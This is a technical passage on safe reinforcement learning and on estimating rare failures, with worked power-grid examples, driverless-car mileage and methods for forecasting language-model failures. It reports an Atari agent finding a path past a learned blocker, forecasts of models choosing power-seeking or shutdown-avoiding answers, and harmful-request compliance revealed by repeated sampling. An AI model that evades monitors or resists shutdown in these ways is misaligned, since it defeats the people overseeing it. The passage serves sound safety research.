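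They define regret as the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when each runs for T steps from the same starting state. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1, because regret includes all the reward the agent lost by its first mistake. A guarantee that average regret approaches zero therefore means that the share of runs with such a mistake also approaches zero.

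Their algorithm achieves this under the same conditions on the mentor's policy as before, with local generalisation for the transitions between states. Its regret and its number of questions both grow no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to constants and logarithmic factors. The proof reuses the survival model. A wrong action can earn less reward at once, or it can lead to worse states and lose up to 1 unit of reward at every later step, for a total of at most T. The survival model bounds such errors by a quantity that approaches zero, so T times this bound grows more slowly than T.

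This theorem suits permanent damage better than damage that is enormous but repairable. It scales rewards to between 0 and 1 per step, so a blackout that causes a loss of 50,000 units counts as a loss of at most 1 if the grid works normally the next day. With one input and 10,000 days, T^(3/4) is 1,000, so the regret bound, ignoring constants, allows about 1,000 such blackouts. The same algorithm has a bound for the survival model that shrinks as T^(−1/4) and is about 0.1 here, again ignoring constants. A designer who wants to avoid repairable blackouts should treat them as catastrophes and use the survival bound.

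The number of inputs is a more serious problem. The table shows how quickly the bound on the share of steps with a question decreases, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Inputs describing the state | Share after a million steps | Steps until the share is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 18% | 100 million |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

A controller that decides once a day would need 27 years with one input and about 270,000 years with three. These are worst-case bounds, so a real agent might need to ask far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because of these rates and partly because building the set of candidate policies takes a lot of computation. They suggest starting the agent with recorded examples so that it doesn't have to ask about every region of the state space.

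### Two agents that reason about possible worlds

Kosoy's agent and the agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) also ask for help, but they decide when to ask by Bayesian inference over possible models of the world. The table compares them with the 2025 algorithm.

| | Kosoy | Cohen and Hutter | Plaut and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | one of finitely many models, with finitely many states and actions | one of a countable list of models, which may depend on the entire past | unknown, but similar states behave similarly |
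| The mentor | never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action | follows one of a countable list of policies | follows a policy from a known, learnable class |
| Reward | approaches the best possible | eventually at least the mentor's | approaches at least the mentor's |
| Questions | bound on their number | probability approaches zero, with no rate | bound on their number |
| Computation | updating every model | feasible only for very simple lists of models | a large set of policies and a measure of distance |

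#### Delegating until an action is known to be safe

Kosoy's agent regularly draws one model at random, according to its current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that model. Each model includes a description of how the advisor behaves. Before each action, the agent checks all the models that are still plausible, and if the advisor would never take that action in any one of them, it delegates the decision to the advisor.

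Suppose a blackout would shut the grid down permanently, and the agent considers two models equally likely. In the first, lean reserves are harmless and the advisor uses them on 10% of days. In the second, they can cause a blackout, so the advisor always keeps full reserves. Whenever the agent draws the first model, it wants to run lean, but it delegates to the advisor because lean reserves can cause a blackout in the second. If the advisor runs lean even once, the second model is false. If the advisor keeps full reserves on 44 delegated days, the probability of the first model falls below 1%, and an agent with a 1% cut-off discards it. The agent has then learned from the advisor's caution, without seeing a blackout, that lean reserves are dangerous.

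With suitable settings, the bound on average regret shrinks as the fourth root of 1 − γ. Making the effective horizon 10,000 times as long cuts this bound to a tenth and increases the number of delegations about tenfold. Both also grow roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of models, so 100 times as many models multiplies each by about 1,000. The agent can outperform its advisor, who only has to take the best action occasionally, but this depends on the true model being in the list.

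#### Assuming the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter want to prevent failures that nobody has thought to describe. Their agent ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable until they cover a share β of its belief, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy that does best in the least favourable of these models:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

A pessimistic agent avoids anything new, so it needs a mentor to show it what is possible. At each step, it samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor. If following the mentor under these models would earn clearly more reward than the agent expects from its pessimistic plan, it lets the mentor act. It also lets the mentor act if every plan might earn no reward.

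Cohen and Hutter call their main safety result "probably respecting precedent". Let E be an event that has never happened. With at least the following probability, the agent never causes E for the first time:

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world model μ, and c_E measures how this compares with the prior probability of a variant of μ that is identical until E happens and pays no reward afterwards. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish μ from this variant. If β is high enough, the variant stays among the models that the agent considers, and the agent expects no reward from any plan that begins with E. The designers don't have to describe E in advance, but the list of models must include the variant.

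The required pessimism can be extreme. If w(μ) is 0.1 and c_E is 0.001, β must be at least 0.999999 to keep the probability of failure below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which makes the true model more probable before the agent takes over.

The theorem defines an event as a history and the action that follows it, so it covers the first use of lean reserves but not a blackout that may follow by chance. Once the mentor has run lean reserves for a single day, they have a precedent and the theorem no longer rules them out. The performance results are only asymptotic and don't estimate how long the agent takes to match the mentor. Cohen and Hutter add that environments this general may contain traps, which makes a regret bound impossible.

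### People who block dangerous actions

A person can also watch the agent and stop it. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that stands between any learning agent and its environment. If the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the program blocks it, and the agent stays where it was and receives a large penalty.

Abel and colleagues also derived a rule for a supervisor who knows the value of every action to within an error of β (a different quantity from the pessimism level above). The program blocks any action whose estimated value is more than 2β below the best estimate. This rule never blocks the best action, and every action it allows has a true value at most 4β below the best. In the grid, lean reserves are 4 units a day worse than full ones, so the rule is certain to block them only if β is below 1. The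 supervisor would then have to know the daily blackout risk to within about 20%, and ten years of records are far too few to estimate it that precisely. In richer problems, the agent can also choose a slightly worse action many times, and the losses add up.

In a test on a simple ball-catching game, a program rather than a human overseer blocked any action that would push the paddle above a speed limit. An agent trained without blocking learned to obey the limit almost as well by the end, but its total return over 400,000 actions was about five times worse.

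#### Three Atari games

Saunders and colleagues tested penalties alone, but they also used human overseers. Two of the researchers took turns watching a slowed-down game and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. After about four and a half hours, the team trained a neural network, the "Blocker", to imitate these decisions. They set its threshold low, so that it would err toward blocking harmless actions rather than missing dangerous ones. The Blocker then supervised the agent at full speed for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

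| Game | Catastrophe | Without oversight | With blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | paddle too close to the bottom of the screen | more than 10,000 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | shooting one's own barriers | more than 10,000 | 0 |
| Road Runner | losing a life on the first level | more than 10,000 (one per 200 frames) | one per 10,000 frames |

Blocking didn't appear to slow learning. In Pong, the same Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents with other designs, including one trained to seek catastrophes.

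Saunders and colleagues could never remove the Blocker, because the agent kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after it had mastered Pong, the agent attempted about 12 catastrophes per 1,000 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off both learning and random choice of actions. With learning on, the agent's probability of choosing one catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%.

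Road Runner was harder because the agent could gain points by dying. An early Blocker prevented the agent's usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. This position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose until it was almost as high as it was without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, to one death per 10,000 frames.

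#### How much human time blocking takes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where t_human is the time to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. For Pong the values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, or about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge, and watching them would take a person at least a year.

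In the grid, the rarity of blackouts doesn't lengthen this period, because the overseer judges the controller's choices, not their results. If the controller proposes lean reserves every second morning, it provides 120 examples in 240 days. But the overseer must already know that lean reserves are dangerous. Saunders and colleagues also chose only catastrophes that a last-moment action could prevent. Such an action couldn't save the transformer that fails a year after a storm, so its overseer would have to understand the whole chain of events.

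### Starting from a policy known to be safe

Methods for constrained decision processes can work without a mentor during training if the designers supply enough knowledge beforehand. Plaut and colleagues (2025) distinguish algorithms given the exact set of unsafe actions from those given one fully safe policy. Two methods of the second kind, published in 2021 and 2024, learn unknown constraints without breaking them. They require a starting policy that stays strictly within the limits, and they assume that the agent can observe its safety costs and that someone resets it periodically.

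The agent can use the gap between the safe policy's risk and the limit to experiment. In the grid example, full reserves cause no blackouts, and the operators might accept a 0.1% risk of one each year. If engineers know only that a storm blacks out a lean grid at most 3% of the time, the controller can run lean on about three days a year. It would then meet a storm on a lean day about once in 30 years, and surviving one such storm hardly helps to distinguish a 3% risk from a 1% risk. The method keeps the grid safe, but the controller learns almost nothing about how often storms black out a lean grid. Engineers would learn more, at no risk, from records of near misses under full reserves.

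The system also cannot be reset if the damage is permanent. A safe starting policy therefore helps most with harms that build up gradually and that the agent can measure, such as an electrical transformer heating up, because the agent can move towards the limit in small steps and turn back.

### Whether the mentor is safe

A guarantee that compares an agent with its mentor ensures safety only if the mentor is safe. Running lean reserves causes a blackout every 27 years on average, so 69% of ten-year records would show none, and operators with such a record may look like safe mentors. An agent that copies them has zero regret but causes blackouts at the same rate. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists it may be better to give up the application. Kosoy's condition is stricter, because the advisor must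 never take an action that risks a trap. If a blackout is permanent, an advisor who runs lean reserves even one day in a thousand violates this condition.

A mentor who demonstrates only has to act safely, but one who blocks the agent's actions has to judge plans they would never have made themselves. Cohen and Hutter warn that people may fail to recognise such a plan as dangerous even if they could be trusted not to stumble into it. This difference is small for a controller that can only choose between lean and full reserves, but large for an agent that can rewrite the grid's software.

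### Whether the agent notices that a situation is new

An agent that asks for help only in unfamiliar situations has to recognise them. The theorems in both papers by Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent measures distances between situations perfectly, and the 2025 paper compares this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. Suppose the controller has seen storms, days of high demand and days with a line under repair, but never all three together. Each condition is familiar on its own, so a controller with a poor measure of distance would treat the combination as familiar too.

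The controller may also lack a reading it needs. If it can't observe that a transformer is overloaded, two mornings can give it identical readings even though the mentor would choose differently on each. Plaut and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent sees the full state.

Reward makes these gaps more dangerous, as happened in Road Runner. The agent tried millions of actions and earned points for those that got past the Blocker, so training favoured actions that the Blocker wrongly allowed. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues remove this incentive by learning only from the mentor's answers, not from rewards. An agent using them can still enter an unfamiliar situation by accident without detecting it.

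The Bayesian agents need a suitable list of models instead of a measure of distance. In theory, Cohen and Hutter's list includes, for every event of limited complexity, a model in which that event leads to disaster. A computationally feasible version would have to use a short list, and if lean reserves are harmless in every model on it, an agent that assumes the worst model will still treat them as harmless.

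How much of this risk a designer has to accept depends on how fast the system runs. A person can't review every decision of a car that makes ten a second, so the car has to recognise danger by itself. The grid controller makes one decision a day, so an engineer can review them all, and the job of recognising unfamiliar situations moves from the controller to the engineer. An engineer who relies on the fair-weather tests, in which the automatic cut-off fails only one time in 40, will conclude that lean reserves are worth the risk and approve them every morning.

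## Estimating how often the trained policy fails

Before the utility lets the controller set reserves without an engineer's approval, someone has to estimate how often it will cause a blackout.

### The acceptable rate and the length of the test

The controller saves 1 unit a day and would lose 50,000 in a blackout, so its risk has to stay below the break-even rate of 1 blackout in 50,000 days.

Suppose the controller now receives a weather forecast. It keeps full reserves when the forecast predicts a storm and lean reserves on all other days. The forecast gives no false alarms but misses one storm in ten, so the controller faces a storm with lean reserves on one day in 1,000. One in 100 of those storms brings down the grid, so the true risk is 1 in 100,000 a day. This controller gains about 0.49 units a day on average, so the utility should use it. But nobody knows the true risk yet, and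 the testers have to show that it is below the limit.

If p is the daily failure probability, the chance of n days in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers who want 95% confidence need a test so long that a policy exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a limit of 1 in 50,000, the test takes about 150,000 days without a blackout, or 411 years. After n days without a failure, the highest rate that the testers can't rule out is about 3/n. After ten years without a blackout, that rate is 1 in 1,200, about 40 times the limit.

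The 95% is a property of the test. A controller that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test.

The test also rejects most good controllers. The forecast controller has half the permitted risk, but its chance of running for 150,000 days without a blackout is only 22%. The testers can allow some blackouts if they extend the test. To give the forecast controller an 80% chance of passing while keeping the same confidence, they need about 970,000 days, or 2,700 years, and can accept up to 12 blackouts.

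### Miles for driverless cars

Driverless cars present the same problem. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its reliability. They used US figures for 2013, when Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles. The table gives the miles needed at 95% confidence.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
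|---|---|---|---|
| a rate no higher than people's, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| its own rate to within 20%, if that rate equals people's | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| a rate 20% below people's, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. The second distance is so much longer because estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

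Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Its more detailed figures run to the end of March, when the total was 220.6 million miles.

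| Crashes per million miles, to March 2026 | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 |
| an airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 |
| serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 |

The total is close to the 275 million miles in the first table, but Waymo doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries here, so we can't tell from its record whether the fleet meets the standard for deaths. The published rates imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 50. With three events, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between 82% and 99% if the benchmark is exact. The reduction is clear from so few crashes because it is so large. A fleet only 20% better than people on this measure would need about 540 million miles to show it, according to the formula Kalra and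 Paddock use.

These are Waymo's own figures, although the company draws on crash reports that American regulators require and publishes its methods. A peer-reviewed study had already found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries over 56 million miles, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The human benchmark comes from police records, which miss many crashes. Waymo corrects for this in the figure for all injuries, but not in the figure for serious injuries and deaths. Analysts also cautioned that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

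Lorenzo Strigini, quoted from a mailing list in Derek Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), notes that the mileage argument also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. A company that updates its software while building a long record is measuring an average over many versions. If the utility retrains its controller after 200 quiet years, strictly speaking it has to start the 411 years again, unless other evidence shows that the new version is at least as safe.

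### Importance sampling on the grid

In a simulator, testers can shorten the test by making storms more common and weighting the results. How much this saves depends on the variance of a single simulated day. For a grid that always runs lean, let Y be the weight of the day's weather if a blackout occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The average of Y is the true risk p, and the relative standard error after n days is

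$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y^2]}{p^2}-1}$$

With natural weather, all weights are 1 and E[Y²] equals p, which is 1 in 10,000. A standard error of 10% of p then requires about 1,000,000 days, which would include about 100 blackouts. If half the days are stormy, blackouts occur on 0.5% of days, and each has a weight of 0.02. Then E[Y²] is 0.005 × 0.02² = 0.000002, and about 20,000 days are enough for the same standard error.

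The testers can go further with the chain of events in which a storm knocks out two lines, each with a one-in-five chance, and the automatic cut-off then fails one time in four.

| What the testers change | Weight of each blackout | Simulated days for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| half the days are stormy | 0.02 | 20,000 |
| every day is stormy | 0.01 | 10,000 |
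| every day is stormy and both lines always fail | 0.0004 | 300 |

If the testers also forced the cut-off to fail, each simulated day would end in a blackout with a weight of exactly 0.0001. A single day would then give the answer, but only by multiplying four numbers the testers already knew. Forcing storms every day is correct only if nothing except a storm can cause a blackout.

### Learning from weaker agents where to look

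When testers don't know which conditions to make more frequent, they can train a neural network to predict failures, as Uesato and colleagues did. For each starting condition x, the network estimates f(x), the probability that the agent fails in an episode that starts from x. In their driving task, x is the shape of a race track and a failure is a collision with a wall. In their humanoid task, x is the robot's starting pose and a failure is a fall.

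The finished agents fail too rarely to give the predictor network enough examples of failure. Uesato and colleagues therefore used episodes already recorded during training, when the agents were weaker and sometimes acted at random. Each record contained the starting condition, the stage of training, the amount of randomness and whether the agent failed. The researchers excluded episodes from the earliest stage, when the agents failed very often.

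To find a single failure, the program draws 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. To estimate the failure rate, it

1. draws a starting condition at its natural frequency, accepts it with probability √f(x), and otherwise draws again;
2. runs the agent from the accepted condition and records C = 1 if it fails and C = 0 if it doesn't;
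3. repeats both steps until it has T runs, then calculates

$$\hat P=\frac{Z}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{C_t}{\sqrt{f(x_t)}}$$

Z is the average of √f over a large number of natural starting conditions. The program can calculate it without running the agent.

Oversampling each starting condition in proportion to the square root of its failure probability minimises the variance of the estimate. If p(x) is the natural frequency of a condition, q(x) its frequency in the test and f(x) its failure probability, the variance depends on the sum of p(x)²f(x)/q(x), which is smallest when q is proportional to p√f. A condition that is 100 times as risky as an equally common one should therefore get 10 times as many runs. Oversampling in proportion to f would put too many runs on the riskiest conditions.

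The table's figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents, so the ratios don't match exactly. The lower half gives the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three at 95% confidence.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one failure, random testing | 1,000 episodes | 110,000 episodes |
| Finding one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
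| Reduction | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Estimating the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimating the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Reduction | 14 times | 34 times |

The reduction is much smaller for estimating the failure rate than for finding a failure, because a search needs only one failure of any kind, while an estimate has to cover all kinds in the right proportions. The search also saved time on the humanoid task, where random testing took 77 hours on average to find a failure and the search took 6 minutes, after 70 minutes to train the predictor.

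Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the conditions in which the agent had failed during training. On the humanoid task this often worked better than random testing, but one agent had learned to handle all of those conditions and still failed in others. When they used the predictor to choose among 50 versions of an agent, they picked one more than three times as reliable as the version they picked using random testing. Reliability didn't rise steadily during training, so the latest version was not a safe choice either.

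#### When strong and weak agents fail differently

The method assumes that the finished agent fails in the same kinds of situation as its weaker versions, but less often. In the ideal case, the failure probability is g(x)h(θ), where g measures how hard situation x is and h measures how weak the agent is at stage θ. The predictor then needs to learn only g. If it overestimates every risk by the same factor, that factor cancels between Z and √f in the formula.

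Suppose instead that early versions of the controller failed only in storms, but the finished one also has a software fault that causes a blackout on one fair day in 10,000. The true risk for a grid that always runs lean is then about 2 in 10,000. A predictor trained on the early versions assigns almost no risk to fair days, so 99.9% of the simulated days might have storms. A test of 10,000 days would then include about ten fair ones, with a 0.1% chance of the fault appearing on any of them. In 999 tests out of 1,000, the estimate would be about 1 in 10,000, half the true risk. In the remaining test, the single fault would have a weight of 990 and raise the estimate to about one blackout every ten days. The estimates are still correct on average over many tests, but that doesn't help a utility that runs only one.

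Uesato and colleagues mention some protection against this. A predictor trained on weak agents usually overestimates the risk, and the humanoid predictor gives higher estimates for unfamiliar poses. Testers can also run random tests in parallel and use the resulting estimate if they find several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. But if both the old and the new failures are very rare, random testing finds neither, and testers again depend on the predictor. They can at least report the upper limit from the rule of three beside the predictor's estimate.

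### Stress testing, splitting and dense reinforcement learning

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way for a policy to fail. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test a system that prevents aircraft collisions. A second learning agent controls the disturbances, such as wind or sensor noise, while the policy under test reacts to them. This agent's reward is the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, minus a penalty if the episode ends without a failure. Among sequences that lead to failure, the most probable one therefore scores highest.

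In the lean grid, the probability that a storm takes out both lines and the cut-off then fails is 1 in 10,000 (natural logarithm −9.2). Suppose both lines could also fail independently on a fair day, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000, and that the cut-off then fails one time in 40. This sequence has a probability of about 1 in 40 million (logarithm −17.5), so the adversary selects the storm. Engineers can use this result to decide which failure to repair first. The probability of the selected sequence is only a lower limit on the failure rate, because many less likely sequences may together add a greater risk.

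Multilevel splitting does estimate the rate. The testers define stages on the way to a failure, save the simulator's state whenever a run reaches the next stage, and start new runs from the saved states. The failure probability is the product of the shares that get from each stage to the next. For the grid, the testers could

- simulate 1,100 storms, of which about 220 knock out the first line;
- start 1,100 runs from those states, of which about 220 lose the second line;
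- start another 1,100 runs from there, of which about 275 end in a blackout.

Multiplying the three shares by the 1% chance of a storm gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 10%. This takes 3,300 short runs, compared with a million simulated days. Unlike importance sampling, splitting doesn't require testers to change probabilities in the simulator, but it does require a measure of how close the system is to failure. Uesato and colleagues avoided related methods because they observed only whether an agent failed, which gives no intermediate stages. A software fault that shuts down the grid without warning has no intermediate stages either.

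In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained the other cars in a simulator to create dangerous situations for the car under test. Because nearly every moment of driving is uneventful, they removed such moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. The surrounding cars drive normally until a critical moment, when they may cut in or brake more often than real drivers do. Importance weights correct for those changes. Feng and colleagues reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. That would reduce 8.8 billion miles to between 88,000 and 8.8 million, but most of the reduction depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave. The method also needs a rule for recognising critical moments, and a danger that the rule overlooks gets no extra tests.

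### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Companies test language models on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release them to users who send billions. Dorman and Gillman (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that events never observed in development are therefore likely to become prominent in use.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, looked for information in the queries that had not yet caused a failure. The same query can produce different answers, so each has an elicitation probability, the chance p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score and assume that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share S of queries with a score above ψ follows a straight line:

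$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),\qquad \ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the same branch of statistics as the generalised Pareto fit.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity. One query in 10,000 should then have a probability above about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 above about 1.7%. The testers can forecast this even though no query in the test had more than a tiny chance of causing a failure.

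Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast results for up to 90,000 later ones. In 72% of cases, the forecast probability for the most dangerous query was within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. They also forecast whether a model would choose answers that increase its own power or keep it from being shut down, and their forecasts of the highest probability were typically off by 5 percentage points. That test used multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does in open-ended use.

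An estimate that is off by a factor of ten is acceptable as an early warning, but in the grid an error that large would reverse the decision. The most dangerous query also accounts for only part of the risk. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues can forecast this combined risk too, but their typical error was a factor of about 20, even with 1,000 test queries.

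#### Queries unlike those in the test

Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, so they didn't examine what happens when users change their behaviour. Even with a common source, a small test may miss a rare kind of query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* used the same method to forecast how likely each model was to begin its answer with an offensive word when given real user prompts marked as toxic. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which the paper chose because the error was large, 250 prompts were used to forecast the result for 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

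Besides random error, the paper identifies two reasons a forecast can be wrong. The tail may curve upwards instead of following a straight line, or the test may lack a rare kind of input. No forecaster can correct for the missing input if the model's behaviour on common inputs is little guide to its behaviour on rare ones, so the paper proposes changing the model. During training, the program repeatedly splits a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large deployment set, uses the test set to forecast the worst scores in the deployment set, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error. It makes only changes that lower a task's risk, so that the model can't become more predictable by becoming more dangerous.

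The method also works for agents trained by reinforcement learning. In a small grid world with rare traps, it reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, though ordinary training for higher return did about as well. With the forecasts recalibrated afterwards, the factors were 52 for the method and 26 for ordinary training. However, the large training set has to contain the rare traps, so the method has the same gap as the original forecast for any catastrophe missing from the training tasks.

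#### Rare answers to a single query

Jones and colleagues need the elicitation probability of each query, which takes a lot of computation to measure when it is small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) showed that checking a single answer per request can miss many failures. The study sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. The ranking of models by safety also changed with the number of answers.

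To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They sample from a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. With 500 to 1,000 samples, their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Like the use of weak agents by Uesato and colleagues, the method depends on the modified model failing in the same ways as the original. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can shift a probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to others.

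*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method related to splitting that samples only from the original model. As the model writes, the method repeatedly shifts the remaining samples to unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. It estimates that likelihood from the model's internal activity, which serves as the measure of closeness that splitting requires.

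### What to report besides the mean return

The forecast controller's mean return is about 0.49 units a day. A controller that saved 0.49 units a day without any risk would have the same mean, so the operators can't judge the risk from the mean alone. The table shows what a fuller report could contain.

| Item | Entry for the forecast controller |
|---|---|
| Acceptable failure rate | 1 in 50,000 days, from a saving of 1 unit and a loss of 50,000 |
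| Record on the real grid | no blackout in 3,650 days, so the 95% upper limit is 1 in 1,200 |
| Estimate from the simulator | 1 in 100,000, with a 95% interval from 1 in 125,000 to 1 in 84,000 |
| Basis of that estimate | 100 blackouts in 20,000 simulated days, half of them with a storm missing from the forecast, each blackout with a weight of 0.002 |
| Losses in bad years | an average of about 17,900 units in the worst 1% of years |
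| Assumptions that could reverse the decision | the forecast misses more than two storms in ten, or more than 2% of storms bring down a lean grid |
| Kinds of failure tested | storms with one or two lines down; no test of faults in the control software |
| Version and conditions | the exact software, the season and the equipment in service |

The real record and the simulated estimate belong in separate rows because the record is too short and the estimate depends on the simulator. The interval in the third row covers only random error, so it would be just as narrow if the forecast actually missed three storms in ten and the controller were losing money. The number and weights of the simulated blackouts show whether the estimate depends mostly on many failures or on one with a very large weight.

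A report should also state how many controllers the designers tested before choosing one. A controller exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the 150,000-day test. If the designers run 50 such controllers through the test in a simulator, there is a 92% chance that at least one passes, so the chosen controller needs a fresh test.
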